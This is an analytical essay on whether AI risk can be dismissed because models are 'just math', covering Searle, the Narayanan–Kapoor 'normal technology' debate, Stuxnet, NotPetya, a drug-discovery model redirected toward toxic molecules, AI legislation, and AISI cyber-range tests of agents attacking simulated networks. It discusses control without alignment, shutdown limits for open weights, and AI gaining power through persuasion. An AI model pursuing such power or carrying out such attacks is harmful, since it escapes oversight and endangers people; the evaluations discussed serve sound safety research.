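The argument about AI concerns functions, not pains or memories, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so anything that produces the same pairs computes the same function. Someone running the toy model with pencil and paper would get the same 66.5% for "delete" as a chip. Joseph Weizenbaum, an early computer scientist, showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

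That example comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the paper with the Chinese symbols. Searle is the best-known opponent of the idea that running a program could be enough for thought, and he accepts that programs can run on almost anything. Course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library quote his one condition, that the substance be "able to carry the program". (In practice, chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which can occasionally change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.)

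Critics who call a model harmless because each multiplication is harmless commit the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a picture stored as 1s and 0s can still show flowers in natural light. Reasoning from parts to whole sometimes works, since a wall weighs more than a kilogram if every brick in it does. But a wall of harmless bricks can fall on someone, because its safety depends on how the builder arranged them. A language model's behavior similarly depends on the values of its weights, and changing one of them was enough to make "read" more likely than "delete".

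### Searle's storm

Searle's paper also contains an argument that people often use against fears about AI. He wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm "will leave us all drenched", or that a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would then suppose that a simulation of understanding actually understood anything. People who apply this argument to AI's dangers say that a model only simulates a hacker, and that a simulated hacker is no more threatening than simulated rain.

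Searle didn't draw that conclusion. His paper is about understanding, and in it he wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", meaning that the machine doesn't understand that "4" stands for the number four. Its totals are still correct, and a shopkeeper can use them to charge customers.

The usual reply to the storm example extends this point from sums to other products made of information. If a simulated mathematician writes an argument in which each line follows from the ones before, the result is a proof. A chess program's move can win the opponent's queen even if the program has no understanding of what a queen is. Code written by a simulated programmer runs like any other code, including when it is designed to break into other people's computers.

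A simple test of whether the substrate matters is whether a complete description of the product would do the product's job. A complete description of a proof is itself a proof, but a complete description of a glass of milk is not drinkable.

The reply therefore covers only some of the steps in a harmful plan. It covers writing a recipe for a poison, which passes the test, but not the physical work of obtaining the ingredients, making the poison without being poisoned, and delivering it. A model might give good advice at every stage, but someone still has to carry out these physical steps, and a supplier, a colleague or a locked door could stop the plan along the way.

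A cyberattack has fewer such steps because its targets already accept instructions as data, and some of them control pumps, valves or power switches. Even a simulated rainstorm, Searle's example, could cause a real flood if an engineer let the simulation operate the gates of a dam and its forecast was wrong.

### What the argument does not prove

Yudkowsky and Soares use human history to argue that some functions are enough for great harm. "Mere chemistry landed on the moon," they write, and the chemistry in human brains also invented nuclear weapons. That is true, but building those weapons also took uranium, factories and many thousands of workers.

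Premise 3 can be established without appealing to capability. A coin toss could cause a catastrophe if somebody wired the result to a missile launcher, though nobody would call the coin capable. Almost any function, including the toy model's, is enough if it has unlimited access and there are no defences, but no function is enough without access. The premise is secure, but we can conclude very little from it about a particular model until we specify the model's access and the defences against it.

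Similarly, the comparison with brains counters the claim that arithmetic cannot cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because harmless pocket calculators do arithmetic too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that a new program is dangerous, and then learn that it runs on arithmetic. To update, you multiply the odds that it is dangerous by the probability that a dangerous program runs on arithmetic, divided by the probability that a harmless one does. All programs run on arithmetic, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the chance stays at 2%.

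Around 1990, mathematicians proved that a network with enough non-linear steps, even in a single layer, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. This makes it hard to argue that multiplying, adding and zeroing are too simple to reproduce what an expert does. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that the network will fit in any computer.

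Yudkowsky and Soares ask why being "made of math" should stop AIs from doing more complex things tomorrow when it hasn't stopped them from writing poetry or driving cars. This is a fair challenge to sceptics who think arithmetic itself limits what AIs can do. Other sceptics may have better reasons to expect a limit, such as a lack of training data for a task or of any easy way to check success, and measurements could show whether they are right.

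### Where the substrate does matter

The material a system runs on can't change which function it computes, but it can greatly change how fast the system computes it. The K2 model needs about 47 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about 1,500 years to produce a single token. K2 done with pencil and paper would be too slow to endanger anyone, even though it would compute the same function as K2 on chips.

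Software is also easy to copy. The K2 model's 758 gigabytes of weights would take about an hour and 40 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A human expert's skill takes years to teach, and has to be taught again to each new student.

Aaronson points out that AI is "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible", which is why he never wants to frame AI art. He could get a thousand equally good pictures by refreshing the page. This repeatability is a serious advantage for an attacker who can recognise a success, because he can run the same request a thousand times and keep the result that works. It also helps safety testers, who can put a model a thousand times in the same situation that might lead it to misbehave, which an employer cannot do with a person. But copies of a model share its flaws, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

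An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly treats apocalyptic AI risks as closer to science fiction than reality, but it takes scale more seriously. AI can do things in greater volume and faster than ever before, and the writer can't stop thinking about the risks.

Other physical differences make AI easier to control. A brain uses about 20 watts, which it can get from almost any food, while a large model needs specialised chips, a lot of electricity and someone willing to pay for both. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a government can find and regulate them.

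The O'Reilly essay advises pulling the plug if you notice an AI manufacturing paper clips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal whatever the consequences. The advice is sound if somebody notices in time, has the authority to act and knows where to cut the power. These conditions are easiest to meet when a model runs only on its developer's servers. Kimi K3 can't be shut off from one place because anyone can download its weights. Cutting the power also doesn't undo what a model has already done, such as sending stolen files to a stranger.

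### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the strongest rival view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect AI to become far more capable but deny that capability alone would make it powerful. They call AI "normal" because they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

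Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they separate it into capability and power, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A brilliant prisoner with no visitors is very capable but has little power. The title of The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), summarizes the claim well.

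They argue that a technology has to go through several stages before it changes much. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by firms is diffusion. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. One of the essay's examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

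The distinction between capability and power also shapes Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who expect superintelligence tend to treat the step from capability to power as automatic, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, through the institutions, incentives and regulation that determine how much power a capable system gets.

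They also place many of the defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

None of this depends on models being "just math". Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the whole numbered argument and say that the work to be done is on its two conditions, access and defences.

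### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It also cites a survey in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

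Narayanan and Kapoor write that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

Most of these figures measure the use of models for advice, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't given it the power to prescribe. But average adoption is the wrong measure of catastrophic risk, because a criminal group can try a new model without a regulator's approval, however cautious hospitals are. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a much weaker reason to expect safety.

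Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree, at least in part. In a September 2025 restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say their economic and safety arguments don't overlap much. Their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without alignment, that is, without first making sure its goals match ours. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The methods include audits, continuous monitoring and giving a system only the permissions it needs.

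The AI Futures Project thinks such control will be valuable at first but inadequate later. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but an organisation facing an adversary like Mossad also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. Staff loyalty here corresponds to AI alignment. The analogy works only if AI becomes hostile and as capable as such an adversary. The group expects a loop of self-improvement to produce that capability within two to ten years.

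Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement wouldn't be decisive, because many limits on a system's power are outside the system. A model that redesigns itself still has to wait for clinical trial results. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, a system could use persuasion to turn capability directly into power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, a prediction that experiments can test.

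The two sides also dispute whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence isn't measurable on a single scale. The AI Futures Project cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible definition. The parody is a good answer to the objection about definitions, but it doesn't show that capability brings power, because a capable system may still need outside resources to act.

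People might also give AI this power voluntarily. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Narayanan's "normal" future seems to include AI making most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. The writer worries about having misunderstood the view, and Narayanan and Kapoor do expect people to supervise AI, which they think will become a growing share of human work. But someone who approves thousands of decisions a day without time to examine them has little actual control.

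In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and they hardly discussed it. Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, whose first question is how to measure progress towards such self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They want a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience, with alignment as only one part. So even the best-known critics of equating capability with power think the outcome depends on defences that people have yet to build.

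### Four variables

Risk depends on at least four things:

- **Capability** is what the model can reliably get done.
- **Access** covers the tools, accounts, materials and people that its outputs can reach.
- **Intent or disposition** is the user's purpose or, when a model acts without being asked, its tendency to take harmful actions.
- **Defences** are whatever detects, blocks or limits the harm.

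Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought people's intentions mattered most. He wrote that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine, a line quoted in the introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. A model's own disposition needs separate attention.

We can estimate the chance that a single kind of attack succeeds in one year by multiplying the probabilities that someone attempts it, that the attacker has the necessary access, that the model is capable enough, and that the defences fail. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The numbers below are invented.

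| Case | Attempt | Access | Capability | Defences fail | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.15% |
| Better model, nothing else changes | 20% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 0.60% |
| Better model also gains access and defeats defences | 20% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 2.40% |
| Better model, much better defences | 20% | 30% | 40% | 5% | 0.12% |

The last three rows have the same increase in capability, but the risk rises sixteenfold in one of them and falls slightly in another. The AI Futures Project expects greater capability to raise the values in the other columns, as in the third row. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can get something like the last row if institutions work to bring it about.

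## What earlier dual-use technologies show

The probabilities in that table were invented, but code has caused documented losses. Computer programs broke industrial machinery in Iran around 2010 and disrupted operations at some of the world's largest companies in 2017. Neither attack involved a language model. Both cases test the claim that mere calculation can't do physical or large-scale harm.

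Many people argue that AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one that can be used for both good and harm. If so, past government rules on nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and encryption may help show how to handle AI, and whether governments can sensibly restrict a calculation.

### Broken centrifuges

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It reached tens of thousands of computers on three continents but was harmless to most of them. Its likely target was Iran's underground plant at Natanz, which enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at supersonic speeds. When Warrick described the attack's effects in the Washington Post (*Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*), nobody had claimed responsibility, but many security experts suspected American and Israeli intelligence.

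United Nations inspectors had cameras at the plant's exits. Over about six months from late 2009, they watched workers repeatedly carry out broken equipment. Two European diplomats who had seen the inspectors' files said the workers removed 900 to 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

These centrifuges broke often even without an attack. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. That would be about 450 machines in six months, so Stuxnet may have caused only about half of the losses. Albright and his colleagues thought the worm was a reasonable explanation for the damage, but they couldn't confirm that the plant had the equipment Stuxnet was designed to target.

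Iran's production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady for months. Jones (2011) emphasized that steadiness above all in *What Cyber Attack?*. Albright and his co-authors still called the effect of the Stuxnet cyberattack "significant" in a February 2011 report (covered in *Dawn*), although they agreed that Iran had kept stockpiling.

These doubts are about how much damage Stuxnet did. Damage to a single centrifuge would be enough to refute the claim that calculation can't do physical harm. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had good reason to play the attack down, but he still admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

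Stuxnet is much weaker evidence that code can cause a catastrophe. Its makers had detailed knowledge of the plant that few attackers could match, and Iran used its stock of spare parts to replace the broken machines within months, despite international sanctions.

### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya did far more damage without breaking any machinery. In June 2017 it spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to businesses and government offices in more than 60 countries. It was a wiper, a program that destroys data, though it looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

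Six large victims reported losses totaling nearly $2.3 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx $400 million, the French construction company Saint-Gobain $384 million, the shipping company Maersk $300 million, the snack maker Mondelez $188 million and the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser $129 million. The total meets the broad definition of catastrophic harm, though a court might not count lost sales as the property damage that California's SB 53 requires.

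The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Wired (reproduced in Xanni, 2018). *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of 24 costly cyber events since 1998, shows that such figures rest on little evidence. Johansmeyer found five estimates for NotPetya. Two, $3 billion and $57 billion, were the ends of a single range from the research organisation RAND, and he excluded both as outliers. The other three ranged from $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion came from an off-the-cuff remark he had made himself at an insurance workshop. He chose $10 billion because he considered the White House the most credible source.

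Estimates of where the harm fell conflict even more. Axios reported that the security firm ESET said 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, puts Ukrainian losses at $560 million, less than 6% of $10 billion. ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than money, in which case both figures could be right.

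This history gives sceptics considerable support. NotPetya ranks only tenth on Johansmeyer's inflation-adjusted list, and all 24 events on it cost between $350 billion and $380 billion in total over 27 years, depending on which of his tables one adds up. Fourteen of them happened before 2005, so these attacks have become rarer as the internet has grown. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* finds that hurricanes and hailstorms cost more in an ordinary year than such attacks did in 25 years. Johansmeyer concludes that cyberattacks pose no existential threat to an economy. He also puts little trust in scenarios that extrapolate so far from so little data, such as one from the insurance market Lloyd's of London that imagined a $3.5 trillion loss from an attack on the financial system.

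That is a good reason not to assume that a cyberattack would be ruinous. It is less reliable for predicting attacks with AI, because the attackers on the list had to rely on scarce human skill. If language models make that skill common, the number of past attacks will be a poor guide to the number of future ones, even if the typical loss from each stays about the same.

### Forty thousand candidate poisons

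In 2020, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, was invited to a conference on chemical and biological weapons to speak about how somebody might misuse drug-discovery software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try it with their own program, MegaSyn, which proposes new molecules and predicts their effects. They normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects, but this time they had the program look for toxic molecules.

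A drug-discovery program proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published an account in 2022 as a warning. They didn't synthesise or test any of the molecules, and they chose not to narrow down the list.

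The program listed 40,000 molecules in six hours, but these were untested predictions, not weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that such a fast supply of candidates could still speed up the work. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the demonstration showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design program, but left open whether any particular molecule on the list is as toxic as predicted.

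The MegaSyn episode is evidence against judging a program by the operations it performs. The same kind of arithmetic on the same sort of computer produced candidate medicines or candidate poisons, depending on what the researchers asked for. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina said of the run. MegaSyn is a neural network for chemistry, not a language model, so the episode is not evidence of what a chatbot can do.

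### Nuclear technology, biology and encryption

People who want strict control of AI often compare it with nuclear technology, while those who want it left alone often compare it with encryption. Both comparisons are partly right. Five properties matter most for whether controls can work.

| | Scarce materials | Ease of copying | Civilian use | Visibility of misuse | Gain for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
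| Nuclear technology | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Low, because every weapon needs new material | Mainly power and medicine | Fairly high under inspection | Small |
| Biology | Some pathogens and equipment | Organisms copy themselves, but growing them takes skill | Very broad | Low, because an outbreak may look natural | Large, through vaccines and tests |
| Encryption | None | Almost free | Very broad | Very low, because hiding things is its purpose | Very large |
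| Language models | Advanced chips, for training and for heavy use | Almost free once the weights are public | Very broad | High on a developer's servers, low elsewhere | Large, but attackers gain too |

The nuclear comparison works best for training, because training depends on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could count those chips much as inspectors at Natanz counted centrifuges.

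The comparison fails once training is over. Someone who steals a bomb has only one bomb, and someone who steals the plans still needs uranium, but someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can give it to a million other people. Stuxnet could also be copied, and Albright warned that it was now a "model code for all to copy" and adapt for attacks on other industrial plants. Governments can also keep enriched uranium from nearly everybody without much disruption to their lives, but millions of people use language models at work.

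Biology is a closer match to language models in how widely it is used and how hard it is to spot misuse in time. It is also the clearest example of a technology that helps defenders. In *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues (2026) describe AI-designed proteins that could detect dangerous agents or help prepare for a pandemic, but they warn that freely available design tools also make misuse easier.

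But biological work is physical, so suppliers and colleagues have chances to notice a plot. They would have few such chances if someone used a language model to attack a computer. Models are easier to manage in one respect, because a copied model needs a person or another program to supply a computer and run it, while an escaped germ can keep spreading without help.

Of the earlier dual-use technologies, encryption most closely resembles a downloadable language model, because both are information that is easy to copy and impossible to recall after publication. But a cipher only scrambles and unscrambles messages, so it helps a criminal hide what he was already doing, whereas a language model could also explain how to commit the crime or carry out part of it. Encryption also strongly favours defence, since a bank with good ciphers is safer from thieves even if the thieves have good ciphers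 too. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, so a company that is slow to repair its systems may end up worse off.

### When encryption was a munition

Marc Andreessen's claim that restricting AI means restricting mathematics has a precedent in US export controls on encryption. Until 1996, the United States Munitions List, which covers arms that require an export licence, included encryption software as well as tanks and missiles. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing the printed source code of several ciphers, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition.

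Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In May 1999, in Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice, an appeal panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing source code. The full appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never did so because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

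The case is therefore a weaker precedent than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The panel also reasoned narrowly. It relied on the fact that cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas, and it said that much software is not expressive. By that reasoning, Karpathy's *microgpt* has a strong claim to protection, because its 200 lines teach a reader how language models work. A file of 379 billion weights has a more doubtful claim, because nobody learns anything by reading it.

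The policy itself turned out badly. Companies that wanted to sell abroad shipped products with deliberately weak ciphers, and some of the weakness remained after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade encryption. This history supports the warning from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, that restrictions of this kind may weaken security. His opinion piece for Fortune, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024), lists "attempting to regulate math" and building backdoors into phones or cryptography among the policies that he says have failed every time.

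However, the encryption rules did harm by forcing defenders to use weaker encryption. Requiring a company to test its model before release doesn't weaken anyone's encryption, so the failure of those rules is little evidence that a testing rule would fail. Casado himself says export restrictions on chips, the hardware that does the arithmetic, have probably done the United States some good.

### Laws about information

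Every computer file is a long number, but governments still forbid people to sell stolen bank records or release malware like NotPetya. Much of the law governs information. Fraud and libel consist of words. American regulators review some diagnostic software as a medical device, and aviation authorities check an airliner's flight software before the plane carries passengers. These rules depend on what people do with the information or the purpose for which they sell it.

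The treaties on chemical and biological weapons similarly ban the weapons while leaving chemistry and biology legal. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes both treaties as bans on entire categories of weapons, and counts 193 member states for the chemical treaty and 184 for the biological one. The chemical treaty defines a weapon largely by its purpose, so a factory can lawfully use a substance that would be illegal in an artillery shell.

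American courts have had to decide when information counts as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The court held that the publisher was not liable for a defective product, because the book contained ideas and expression. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product. Language models could fall on either side of this distinction, since a chatbot that explains mushrooms looks more like the book and an agent that operates a pump looks much more like the compass.

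These precedents don't make every AI law a good one. Someone can accept that governments may regulate medical software and still object to a rule on general-purpose models, because a regulator can test an X-ray-reading program for its one intended use, while a language model has thousands of uses. The dispute over SB 1047 was roughly about this difference.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill and the predecessor of SB 53, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), developers would have had to be able to shut a model down in an emergency and give "reasonable assurance" that it wouldn't cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That damage threshold is well below what Merck alone lost from NotPetya.

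Andreessen's firm led the opposition. Anjney Midha, another partner, argued that the bill required developers to prove a negative, and that the law should target people who misuse models rather than the models themselves. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) compares the bill to holding a car manufacturer liable for every accident a driver causes in a modified car.

Lovely replies that the bill explicitly said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty", and accuses the firm of lying about it. His article is a polemic too, and the bill changed during the summer, so some of the disagreement may have been about different drafts. Midha's car comparison also helps his case less than he thinks. Car makers don't pay for every accident, but they must meet safety standards before they sell a car and can be liable for defects.

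Casado objected most to the liability. He called SB 1047 the worst of some 600 AI bills in US states because he feared it would amount to policing software developers and break with 30 to 40 years of policy. "Maybe it's something worth doing with AI, maybe," he added in an interview (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). He also acknowledged that venture capitalists have a bias. Andreessen had a further interest because he sat on the board of Facebook's parent company, which opposed the bill.

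AI companies disagreed about the bill more than this suggests. Anthropic offered to support it if legislators removed most enforcement before any harm occurred and instead made a developer liable if a catastrophe happened and its safety plan had fallen short of good practice. The legislature passed an amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Thresholds counted in operations

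The threshold of 10^26 operations is the part of these laws that looks most like regulating arithmetic. It is useful because developers can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross it, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so a model with 104 billion active weights, like Kimi K3, would cross the threshold after about 160 trillion tokens.

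Midha makes a good objection when he compares the threshold with "the amount of steel or electricity used to make a car", which reveals little about what the car can do. His prediction that the threshold would soon cover many more developers is weaker. He expects new methods to produce equally capable models with far fewer operations, but that would let capable models fall below the threshold. Cheaper computing could bring more developers over it, although the bill's condition of $100 million in training costs would have excluded many of them.

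His interviewer made a plainer mistake by describing the threshold as operations per second and claiming that it would have caught an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s. The threshold counts all the operations in a training run. At roughly a billion operations per second, a G4 would have needed about 3 billion years to reach 10^26. The example has some basis in history, because American export rules of 1999 briefly treated the G4 as a supercomputer for buyers in some countries. Those rules did set a limit on speed, which ordinary computers soon exceeded.

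The more serious problem is that the threshold can miss dangerous small models. MegaSyn, for example, ran on an ordinary desktop computer. In his veto message, Newsom warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to address this by setting a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A count of operations is a reasonable way to decide which developers have to run tests, but it can't replace the test results.

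Legislators still regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53, now in force, uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but drops the requirements for reasonable assurance and a means of shutting a model down. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Act protects employees who raise concerns. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and its duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. The K2 team's largest model falls below even the European threshold.

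Montana's Right to Compute Act, by contrast, which the governor signed in April 2025, treats the use of computers for lawful purposes as part of people's rights to property and free expression. State and local restrictions on that use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Of these laws, the Act comes closest to Andreessen's position, but it still allows the government to regulate computation. It requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy, and it can't override federal law.

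### Evidence of marginal risk

Casado's best argument, which doesn't depend on calling AI mathematics, is that new rules should address marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing tools already pose. Suppose 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with search engines and ordinary software, and 23 succeed when they also have a language model. The model adds three successful attacks, so even a perfect rule about models would leave the other 20. A legislature that blamed the model for all 23 might neglect cheaper measures, such as quicker software repairs, that could prevent many more attacks.

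He has other good reasons for asking. Computer crime laws already apply to people who use AI. Past alarms have also been wrong. In 2019, many people thought that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Far stronger models have since been in use for years, and he writes that they have had minimal effects on the threats people face. He says the fear that faked videos would swing the 2024 American election was also a false alarm. A rule based on a false alarm does harm, including to defenders who would have used the restricted tool.

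California's legislature accepted part of this reasoning when it passed SB 53. The law applies a marginal-risk test by making an exception for information that is publicly available elsewhere.

Casado's definition is more demanding, though, because he describes marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that calls for a fundamental shift in policy. If a model raised the number of successful attackers from 20 to 200 and they all used familiar methods, the increase might not qualify. Midha concedes that AI may increase the speed and scale of attacks, but he is not very worried because the methods are the same as before. NotPetya is a good reason to worry about scale even when the methods are familiar. Worms had existed for decades by 2017, and NotPetya caused such large losses because it spread so widely. How much harm a technology adds seems a better test than whether the harm is of a new kind.

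Developers can test a model before anyone else has seen it, so a demand for evidence is partly an argument for requiring them to test their models and publish the results. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared on stage with Casado, is as critical as he is of hasty legislation. But she co-wrote a proposal for evidence-based policy that calls for more transparency about how companies design and develop their models, and for better monitoring after release.

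How much evidence to require before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A rule that cost $10 million a year and guarded against a $10 billion loss would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that loss by a tenth of a percentage point. That change is too small to detect by waiting and counting disasters, so neither the rule's supporters nor Casado could use such a count to show whether the rule worked.

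Some of his examples also hold up less well than others. GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't show that later models are harmless, and he was writing in December 2024, before the incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026. But his question is fair, and researchers can answer part of it without waiting for a disaster by comparing how people do on the same task with and without a model.

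## Experiments on models and on the people who use them

Researchers compare people with and without a model, and they also test models on their own. In those tests, they give a model more computation for the same task or change its weights. Neither change alters the kind of arithmetic the model does.

### A simulated break-in

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills. It imitates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, an attack AISI divides into 32 steps.

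AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The companies don't publish how many weights these models have, so outsiders can't tell which did more arithmetic per token.

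A second comparison avoids that problem because it keeps the weights the same. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. The operator needed no special technical skill to get this improvement, only the money for more tokens. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. That sounds like two-thirds of the attack, but the remaining steps were slower ones. AISI estimated that the 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack. (Its later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours.)

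By the rule of two operations per active weight, a hypothetical model with 100 billion active weights performs 200 billion operations per token. Ten million tokens then take about 2 × 10^18 operations, and 100 million take about 2 × 10^19. Even the larger figure is a hundred-thousandth of the computation the K2 team used to pre-train its largest model. These operations don't count toward the thresholds in laws such as SB 53, which are based on training computation.

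The real figures are probably lower. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the budget for this range as covering input, output and reasoning tokens. An agent's software typically sends the whole session back to the model at every turn, so the budget can count the same page of text many times. The chip can often reuse stored results for that page instead of computing them again. The price also suggests a lot of repeated text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens, which is well below Anthropic's list price for new input.

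### From three runs in ten to every run

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That average matched the best run in the earlier study and exceeded Opus 4.6's average of 16.

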